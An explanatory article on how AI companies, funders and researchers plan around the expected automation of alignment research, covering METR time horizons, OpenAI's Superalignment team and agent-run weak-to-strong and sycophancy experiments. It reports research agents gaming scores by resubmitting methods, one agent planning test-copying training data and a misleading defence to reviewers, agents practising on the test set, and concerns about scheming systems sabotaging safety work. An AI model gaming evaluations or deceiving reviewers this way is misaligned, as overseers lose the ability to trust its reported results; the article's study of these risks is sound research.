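# How funders and researchers have adjusted their plans to the expected automation of alignment research

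## What automated alignment research is, and whose plans it affects

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check the systems closely. It is part of safety research, the wider field of reducing harm from AI. In automated alignment research, AI systems carry out most of the steps, from proposing ideas to testing them. OpenAI's Superalignment team made this a goal in 2023, when no system could do the work. By the second half of 2026, research agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step research tasks with tools such as a code runner) could complete some narrow alignment projects, from the literature search to the final score. AI companies, grantmakers, independent research groups and career advisers now consider the expected automation when they plan, often along with other factors.

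### The steps of an alignment project

Language models tend to flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, when asked a neutral question, a model may correctly answer that astronauts on the Moon can't see the Great Wall of China, but then agree with a user who says they can. Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a particular model does this.

"Why" is too broad to test, so she first narrows the question to whether the habit comes from the stage of training in which human raters score the model's answers, on the theory that raters like agreement. Next she designs a test. She might write 500 factual questions, put each to the model once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. She would do the same with a copy of the model from before the rating stage. Then she writes the code that sends the questions and scores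 the replies, and runs the experiments, several of which will fail for mundane reasons. Suppose the answer changes 10 per cent of the time in the early copy and 40 per cent in the finished model. She then has to interpret the difference. The rating stage may have taught the model to please, or only to attend to what users say, with flattery as a by-product. Last, she has to decide what the finding means for safety: whether a model that gives in on a geography question would also tell an engineer that his unsafe design is sound, and whether a fix that works in the test would work outside it.

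Some of these steps are much easier to check than others. Researchers can see whether code runs, but they have no comparable check on whether the question was worth asking. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the kind of check available. Some research can be judged simply by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, people judge experiments, hypotheses and predictions by well-established methods. In conceptual research, they can rely on little except their own reasoning. Carlsmith considers much of alignment research normal science and is fairly hopeful about automating that part. He is more worried about the conceptual part, because humanity has a weaker record of reaching agreement by argument alone.

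Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws the line between empirical and conceptual research in a slightly different place. Empirical researchers usually design their own benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score), and he thinks this is often the hardest part of their work. But when considering automation, he groups benchmark design with conceptual research, because an agent could run experiments towards a given target long before it could choose the target well. In the flattery project, writing the 500 questions would therefore count as conceptual work, and writing the code that sends them would count as empirical work. He also separates out direct alignment work, which is engineering, such as combing through the training data so that the next version of the model flatters less.

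### Augmented and automated versions of the same project

In AI-augmented research, people lead and use AI for parts of the work. The researcher picks the question about raters, has a model draft the question pairs and write the code, reads a sample of the replies herself and draws her own conclusions. Most AI-assisted research at Anthropic still seems to have worked this way in the autumn of 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. This account covers the company's AI research as a whole, not alignment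 research in particular.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a real example of automated alignment research. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were given sycophancy and nine other failures to mitigate. In the sycophancy case, people chose the failure and defined it precisely, as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. They also chose the model to fix (Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model), the benchmarks, the rules and the budget.

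The agents did the rest of the loop. Four of them compiled a survey of earlier methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

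closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The gap runs from the untrained model's score, the baseline, to a perfect score of 1, so a rise from a baseline of 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean falls to zero if any fraction does, so an agent could not score well by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

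Of the sycophancy methods, 98 per cent trained the model on non-flattering answers it generated itself, an approach the agents took from the existing literature. The loop did not require an answer to the researcher's original question, and a training method can reduce flattery without revealing where it came from. People also still handled the last step, and Chen and colleagues are cautious about it because their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

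The agents also had to be watched for cheating. Across all ten failures, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent planned training data that copied the form of the sycophancy test and worked out how to defend it to the reviewer as more general. None of the attempts to copy a test or mislead the reviewer reached the top three on a leaderboard.

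Full automation would go much further. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The term comes from a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike for a "minimum viable product". Building such an AI need not lead to what Carlsmith calls hand-off, where people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. People could still watch the AI's work and step in when they see a problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, describes and criticises a plan broadly like this. Developers first build agents for empirical alignment work, the stage to which the sycophancy agents belong. They then use those agents to gather evidence that each new generation is safe, automating more of the research as they go,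 and hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform people at all the relevant tasks.

### Why automation became a near prospect

The most widely cited evidence is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024; later accounts put the doubling time at about four months.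 In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's attempt to go beyond them with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the new tasks, designing evaluations, is directly relevant to the second step of the flattery project. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's own researchers scored the models' designs and judged none of them useful.

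Figures from inside the companies show fast growth from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on real research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard to the same kind of data. He calculates that if agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, they can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, whereas METR's chart gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

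Naam's point about the level seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. The upward trend remains, though, since OpenAI's own figures at least doubled in seven months. None of these numbers measures uplift in alignment research, the factor by which AI assistance raises research output per unit of human time. They mainly make it plausible that agents will soon do much of the work of coding and running experiments. The evidence is much weaker that agents will soon choose questions and design tests.

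### Four groups with something to allocate

AI companies allocate staff and computation, and research agents change how much of one can replace the other. In separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computation and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of computation and 40 per cent of headcount.

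Grantmakers, the foundations and funds that pay for research outside the companies, may have to reconsider what a grant should buy. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips on which the experiments ran.

Independent research groups, mostly non-profits and academic teams, decide which questions their own people should work on now, and which might wait for agents or need preparation before an agent can take them on.

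Career advisers and training programmes influence where people spend their careers. The best-known adviser in the field is the non-profit 80,000 Hours (2026), which in October urged staff at AI companies to reassess whether recent events had made their projects outdated. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take applicants from outside the usual hiring channels and pay a stipend, cover costs or charge nothing. Such programmes recruit once or twice a year. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, each yearly cohort will have agents that can manage tasks eight times as long as the previous cohort's agents could.

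### When a change of plan counts as a response

A change counts as a response to expected automation only if the person or organisation that made it says it was one. Other changes count as coincidental, even if they fit that expectation well.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the company pursues automated alignment research because safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Cotton-Barratt expects good automated empirical work to arrive before good automated work of other kinds, and says this raises the priority of work that complements it, such as better specifications of what agents should measure.

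OpenAI's staffing is harder to classify. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers. OpenAI published the figure in a report on how AI accelerates research, but the only prompt it mentions for the growth is its response to the Hugging Face incident of July, when OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems during a security test. The growth therefore coincided with expected automation but was not clearly a response to it. The same is true of the advice 80,000 Hours gave in October. It asked staff to consider whether their project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of its own successors) or to keep it from going badly, which doesn't depend on expecting AI to do alignment research.

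Plans also changed for three other reasons in the same months. One is short timelines, the view that AI able to transform the economy and research may arrive within a few years. METR estimated in a November report that AI development at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast. The report pushed many people towards this view, even though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several of them, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The article adds that even within the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are a few years away. Short timelines and expected automation are easy to confuse because much of the same evidence supports both. But a researcher with short timelines may drop a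 five-year project because five years is too long, regardless of whether people or AI would have done the work.

New money is easier to distinguish from expected automation as a reason for changing plans. A funder whose donors have just become richer may make larger grants whatever it thinks of research agents. In his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, Zvi records Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 and a pledge by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to donate his equity.

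The remaining cause is doubt that technical work will succeed in time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi writes that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if a company builds it in 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Someone might leave a laboratory for policy work because she doubts that technical research, automated or otherwise, will achieve enough, or because she expects agents to do her old job soon. The move alone therefore doesn't show how much she expects from automated research.

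Relying on stated reasons can also mislead. A foundation may shift its budget because of research agents without saying so, and a company that sells such agents has a commercial interest in saying that the agents changed its plans.

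## The reasoning from expected automation to a change of plans

People who give expected automation as their reason for changing plans usually argue that AI systems will soon supply a great deal of research labour, while human researchers are few and slow. AI companies will also use this labour to build more capable systems faster, so safety research will fall behind unless it uses AI labour too. This argument doesn't settle what a particular researcher or funder should do today, and people who accept all of it have made opposite plans.

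### The labour argument

Carlsmith thinks working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and people may have to do it very fast. His main worry is recursive self-improvement. If that happens while safety research still depends on human labour, he expects humans to run out of time, unless the problem needs little work. In his preceding essay, *AI for AI safety*, he calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety.

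He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether people alone could work out how to build a safe superintelligence. He now asks whether they could build an alignment MVP, an AI that matches top human experts at every part of alignment research. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, and they would then have its help with the rest. They might be able to build the MVP even if they could not build the superintelligence alone.

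The labour also has to be available in time. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, so somebody would probably have such systems for at least some time before people lose control. But a company could fail to get good research out of them. Alignment is a young field with few examples to train on, and the company may not have done the tedious engineering that each task requires. It may also use too little computation for the work, or start too late.

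Someone can accept all this and still reject the conclusion. The alignment problem might be easy, or powerful AI might be a long way off. Governments and companies might hold back capabilities research for long enough. AI might help scientists copy human brains into software, and the copies could do alignment research at high speed. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on any of these, but a reader who is more hopeful about a long pause has less reason to rely on automation.

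Safety research could also fall behind despite using AI labour, if that labour helps capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research* tries to forecast which will speed up first. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that should make a field easier to speed up. He combined his ratings with those of three AI models and weighted the factors by importance. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so he expects most capabilities areas to become ten times faster before most safety areas do. The largest contributor to the gap is feedback, or how easily researchers can tell whether they have made progress, on which the safety areas average 3.4 and the capabilities areas 7.5. Computing limits narrow the gap, because extra labour does little for a field that is waiting for chips.

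He spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. One commenter objected that capabilities researchers will soon have a feedback problem too. The obvious way to find out whether a new system is better at week-long tasks is to run it for a week, whereas researchers can study many safety questions with short tests. This seems right for work on agents, though the commenter concedes that it doesn't apply to making existing models cheaper to train and run. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the pessimistic case more strongly, arguing that companies can always check progress in capabilities against something objective, such as revenue. For alignment they depend on human judgement, which may be faulty, and no amount of effort will remove this difference if it is inherent.

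### Greenblatt's estimate of the extra time

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how much AI labour might add to safety work. He assumed that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive within four years. On a view he called quite optimistic, the period before then might include one year with AI that triples the rate of research labour and one year with AI that multiplies it by ten. He supposed that half the benefit would be lost to slow adoption, safety precautions and the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work. That left about six extra effective years, five of them from the tenfold year.

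Greenblatt doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. A year at triple speed adds two years of work and a year at ten times speed adds nine, for a total of eleven. Half of that is 5.5, which rounds to six.

Greenblatt argued that gaining six years on top of four would probably not be enough for a company to make a thorough case that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25 per cent. He put the chance of success under 20 per cent. Even a full year at ten times the speed is a generous assumption, since he expects AI that fast to arrive less than a year before AI that beats experts. Most of the gain also comes from systems that might be scheming, that is, deliberately pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A company would have to show that these systems weren't sabotaging its safety research, and it would have had little AI help in preparing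 that case.

The same numbers are more encouraging for people who want to prepare for automation, because they may be able to avoid some of the lost half. If preparation cut the loss from a half to a quarter, the two fast years would add 8.25 years of work instead of 5.5.

### A worked example

Suppose 500 people do alignment research. Over the next three years they produce 1,500 researcher-years of work. AI then makes each of them ten times as productive, and in the fourth year they produce the equivalent of 5,000 researcher-years, more than three-quarters of the four-year total.

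A team of six is deciding how to spend the coming year. It could do an ordinary experimental project, of the kind that AI will later speed up. In the fast year the whole field does 5,000 researcher-years of work, so it would get through the team's six in about ten and a half hours. If nobody needs the results sooner, doing the project now saves only that much time. The team could instead prepare for the fast year, perhaps by making the field's data and code usable by agents. If this made the fast year 5 per cent more productive, it would add 250 researcher-years of work.

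Six people may not be able to raise a whole field's productivity by 5 per cent, but they would need to raise it by only 0.12 per cent to match the ordinary project. Even if the full 5 per cent took a hundred people a year, the gain would be two and a half times the labour they put in. The comparison still holds if Greenblatt's delays halve the benefit. The fast year then yields 2,750 researcher-years, the ordinary project saves 19 hours, and the 5 per cent gain is worth about 138 researcher-years.

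The example depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the work can run in parallel. A study that follows a model through four successive three-month training runs takes a year no matter how many agents are available, so such a project should start early.

The reasoning also assumes that people can check the quality of the work. If they can't tell sound results from unsound ones, some of the 5,000 researcher-years will produce findings that nobody should rely on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this is likely for much of alignment research.

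The example also assumes that the fast year comes before dangerous systems arrive. If it comes later or not at all, the preparation helps little, and if that is likely enough, the team should do the ordinary project.

### How much less is work worth if AI may redo it?

In *Which questions can't we punt*, the research group Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI may go and how to steer it. It recommends focusing on decisions that people will face before AI multiplies the capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, which it guesses will take about five years. In Forethought's view, many later questions can wait, including much about the alignment of superintelligent AI.

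A commenter worked out how uncertainty about later AI labour affects the value of work done now. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will eventually do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic as people can do now. Today's work would lose almost all its value if that happened and none if it didn't, so on average it loses about half. With a 90 per cent chance of later AI labour, it loses about nine-tenths. If each doubling of effort on a topic adds the same benefit, people should cut their total effort on it by the same fractions.

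An even chance of automation halves the expected value of a project, but that is often not enough reason to switch. Projects differ so much in value that a researcher's best option in one area is often worth more than twice her best option in another. Forethought accepted the mathematics in its reply but disputed the probabilities, because it thinks confidence above 90 per cent in automation is often reasonable. The commenter thinks such confidence is rarely reasonable, because outsiders may lack access to the best systems, people may need the answers early, and AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

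In 2014, before the current language models, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote for the Global Priorities Project about when labour is worth most. Researchers who wait can see a threat more clearly, may have better tools, and may find that somebody else has already done the work. Working early is better when it corrects the direction of a field, improves the researchers' own skills, recruits others, or starts a long sequence of steps. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that labour spent on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

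Ord was thinking of a risk 25 to 35 years away. With only a few years left, a recruit has little time to become useful and recruit others, so his case for growth is weaker now, though his point about later tools is stronger.

### Six possible responses

The argument can support at least six plans. Each needs something more than the forecast that AI will do a lot of alignment research.

| Response | What else has to be true | What would defeat it |
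|---|---|---|
| Build tools for research agents | Slow adoption would otherwise waste much of the AI labour | General-purpose agents soon work as well without the tools |
| Prepare projects for agents | Agents can carry out a well-specified project before they can specify one | Agents learn to specify projects, or can't finish them |
| Save money to buy AI labour later | A dollar will do more good then than now | Other donors' money grows just as fast, or the crisis comes first |
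| Work on what agents do badly | Agents will still be weak at it when people need the answers | Agents improve in time, or people make too little progress |
| Make the first research agents trustworthy | Agents good enough to help could also mislead | Early agents are reliable, or their work is easy to check |
| Turn to governance | Safety research needs more time than competition will allow | Governments and companies do not act, or the research finishes in time |

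Some tools are worth building even if the forecast is wrong. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI runs a process that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. He thought people could already automate many safety pipelines and benefit immediately. He was much more sceptical that the AI of the time could automate research itself, so the value of tools for that purpose depends on later systems.

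Saving money is the most contested plan. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that donors who wait will be able to buy the labour of AI that fully replaces human researchers. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* responds with a simple model in which a donor's impact depends on her share of all philanthropic funding. If she gives $1 billion now, that might be half of this year's total. If she invests it instead, it might grow tenfold to $10 billion. But other donors are waiting to give $100 billion a year, all of it held in AI shares, and that would also grow tenfold, to $1 trillion. Her share would then be about 1 per cent.

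Under this model, cheaper AI labour doesn't justify waiting to spend, because other donors' dollars also buy more. The model assumes that those donors will actually give, and to the same causes. *We need unhobbled donors* adds a practical reason to spend early: new organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and a late donor can't easily make up those years.

Planning to work on what agents do badly requires knowing what they do badly. David Africa cites Google DeepMind's research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess their claims. The work went slowly even though the teams were very strong and had access to automation. Some of the problems were hard to foresee, such as the tendency of AI jurors to agree with one another too much and the lack of benchmarks and datasets to improve against. The research still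 needed a lot of human attention, although this sort of work looks empirical and might seem ready to hand over to agents.

Carlsmith sees governance as a complement to automation because he thinks a frantic burst of automated research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, even if the research were good. *Will we get automated alignment research* suggests a modest measure, in which a company could use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Greenblatt doubts that a company would accept a much longer delay by itself. He thinks a pause long enough to make a strong safety case would last many years and ruin the company's competitive position. Gaining that much time through governance would therefore depend on government action or an agreement between companies, and he considers both unlikely if timelines are short.

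### Why the same forecast supports opposite plans

Much of the disagreement is about how human work and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a fixed amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of each agent.

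In the additive model, if the same 500 researchers got 10 per cent more done in the first three years, they would add 150 researcher-years to a total of 6,500, or 2.3 per cent. In the multiplicative model, if they understood their subject 10 per cent better, the fast year itself would yield 10 per cent more, or 500 more researcher-years. A researcher who believes the additive model might reasonably leave her project to learn how to get safe work out of AI, or to campaign for a pause so that the fast research has time to happen. One who believes the multiplicative model should stay on her project and become as expert as she can.

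A commenter on the post doubted that human expertise would limit progress for long. He expected the bigger obstacle to be that companies couldn't safely use their most capable AI, so he preferred to work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI work that people couldn't check unaided. He added that better oversight would help every research topic, while expertise in one topic helps mainly with that topic. The post's author replied that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether a given use of AI is safe enough, and that developing one would require more fundamental research.

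Each model could be right at a different stage. Most AI-assisted research at Anthropic in late 2026 still depended on people to lead it, which fits the multiplicative model. As agents take over choosing questions and judging results, human understanding should matter less and the additive model should fit better. How much a researcher gains from deeper expertise therefore depends partly on how long people keep leading the research.

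Some people go further and want to bring powerful AI forward so that the most productive period of safety research can begin sooner. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* calls this a bad argument, because bringing that period forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years, when they could work in both periods. In the example, skipping the first three years would lose 1,500 researcher-years and any preparation, without making the fast year more productive.

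### What later agents inherit from early human work

Early work can also shape what agents do later, which the worked example leaves out because it treats an ordinary project as finished once it has produced its results. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful if people can give it to a capable AI as a direction to pursue. Without such agendas, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. The post applies this argument especially to theoretical work on agency and decision-making, which people alone might need decades to make practical.

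The agents that worked on sycophancy are already a small example of such inheritance. They took their main approach from the existing literature, and people had chosen their benchmarks. The example shows how strongly earlier human choices can steer a large amount of automated work, though the agents might have succeeded without the literature.

One commenter on the post warned that agents might entrench a mistaken theory. He guessed that short timelines still cut the value of long-term research by a factor of ten, because people could spend the same hours on existing systems or on policy. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do.

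Other commenters asked who would tell the agents to continue a neglected agenda. If AI companies keep most of their computation for their own research, an outside theorist may first have to persuade their leaders that her work is worth pursuing. Another commenter thought this unlikely to matter, since several companies have plenty of computation and only one needs to sell access to a leading model. But companies may stop selling their best systems once they become dangerous, and then a clear, well-supported agenda would be worth much more than private insights.

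*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* distinguishes between methods and benchmarks. Its author thinks that progress on alignment methods that takes a year today may later take a day, and that much of today's work on them will therefore hardly matter. Some of that work also speeds up AI in the meantime. For example, researchers proposed training models on human ratings in 2017, and five years later the method was crucial in making language models useful.

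The author makes an exception for benchmarks, because designing a good one takes deep understanding that may be hard to automate, and later agents can use it to optimise alignment, as agents already do with capabilities. In METR's recent test, the models failed to design useful evaluations, which supports the exception to some extent for now.

But such benchmarks are hard to make. To test whether a model cheats on coding problems, a researcher must be able to recognise cheating. She could plant weaknesses in the problems and see whether the model exploits them, but this catches only the kinds of cheating she has thought of. Testing for superhuman cheating would require weaknesses more complex than people can easily invent. The author concludes that people will probably need trustworthy AI to help build the tests. The author also concludes that they should aim to pass on a process for making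 new benchmarks, since no fixed set will work for every later system.

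## How AI companies reorganised their alignment work

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, argued in 2022 that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help align more capable systems. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because a machine can work faster than people and try many things at once. It also wouldn't have to be fully aligned, as long as it sometimes produced something useful to researchers.

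Leike's reasons were partly practical. OpenAI's alignment team had more promising projects than people to work on them, and an automated researcher would let a company turn money and computation into alignment research. He also thought people find it easier to judge ideas than to come up with them, so researchers could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. He repeated the point about judging in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. The argument is weaker for a million ideas than for a hundred, because if the judges sometimes make mistakes, a bigger pool contains more bad ideas that look good to them, and they may well pick one.

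Leike recognised that an AI able to do alignment research would be close to one that speeds up AI research in general, and that the general speedup might have the larger effect. But he expected AI to take over machine-learning research anyway, in which case building an AI for alignment research wouldn't change the overall pace.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team with its own budget, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computation to align superintelligence step by step. It aimed to solve the core technical problems by July 2027, and to produce evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had.

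Most of the plan aimed to make the first automated researcher trustworthy. To train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, the team would have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It would also study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them.

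OpenAI staffed its Superalignment team from its existing alignment group and other parts of the company, and invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. It also funded outside researchers through Superalignment Fast Grants. The team is a clear case of a company reorganising in response to expected automation, since OpenAI made building an automated alignment researcher its goal from the start.

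OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. It also didn't specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year (a quarter as much in total), or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

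All of Kahn's sources, who were anonymous, said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to him. The team lasted only ten months, so on the slower schedules it would not yet have been due the full amount. The refused requests are therefore better evidence than the shortfall that OpenAI held the team back.

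Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike resigned two days later, and the company disbanded their team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

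Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories of how to make future models safe. Computing power, product priorities and a boardroom conflict explain the break-up better than a loss of confidence in automated alignment research, which neither side gave as the reason.

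### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A central problem in the team's plan was that people would have to train an automated researcher on work they couldn't reliably grade. No AI system in 2023 was capable enough to test this directly, so the team's main experiment used an analogy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large model to stand in for the superhuman AI.

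They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The large model might have simply learned to copy its teacher's mistakes. The researchers hoped for better because a large model already knows a good deal about many tasks from its earlier training. The labels might only have to show it which task to do. They measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

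PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small teacher model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the large model gets 90 per cent when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the large model does no better than the teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct answers.

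On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a far weaker model at the level of GPT-2. When the team also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the weaker model's labels, the figure rose to nearly 80 per cent. In chess puzzles, large students recovered little from very small teachers, but training a series of increasingly large models, each teaching the next, helped.

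The results were worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies align their assistants. Companies train such predictors on human judgements and then use them to shape an assistant's behaviour. On this task the large model usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, which in the example would take it from 60 to 63 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

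Supervising superhuman models may also be harder than the analogy suggests. GPT-4 had trained on plenty of human-level work before the experiment, but there may be no superhuman work for a future model to train on. A future model will also know human habits well, so it could copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Still, the experiment turned a vague worry about supervision into a number that researchers, and later AI agents, could try to raise.

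### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

In the spring of 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave this problem to nine agents running in parallel on Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. The team included Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the original experiment at OpenAI. The teacher and student were small open models, and their main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

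Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, and the agents chose their own ideas and experiments.

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, working a combined 800 hours, reached 0.97 in another five days. In the earlier example, these scores would correspond to about 67 and 89 per cent correct answers.

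The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computation for their experiments. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers for its August study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not including computation. The agents got a much higher score for roughly the same money.

But the comparison favours the agents, which could invent new methods while the two researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents practise on the test set. Tests on new data are therefore more informative than the 0.97 result.

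Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports two such tests. In the first, the researchers took two methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and code. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

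In the second, Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. The method compares the teacher's labels with the student's own initial predictions to work out which kinds of example the teacher tends to get wrong, and relies less on the teacher's labels for those examples. After training on the corrected labels, the improved student helps to correct them again. Sonnet 4 gained half a point, which was within the noise.

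Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list its PGR as 0.78, well below the record. A stronger method might have done better. The researchers suspect that their way of reading Sonnet 4's preferences was too crude. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with, which other models and datasets may not share.

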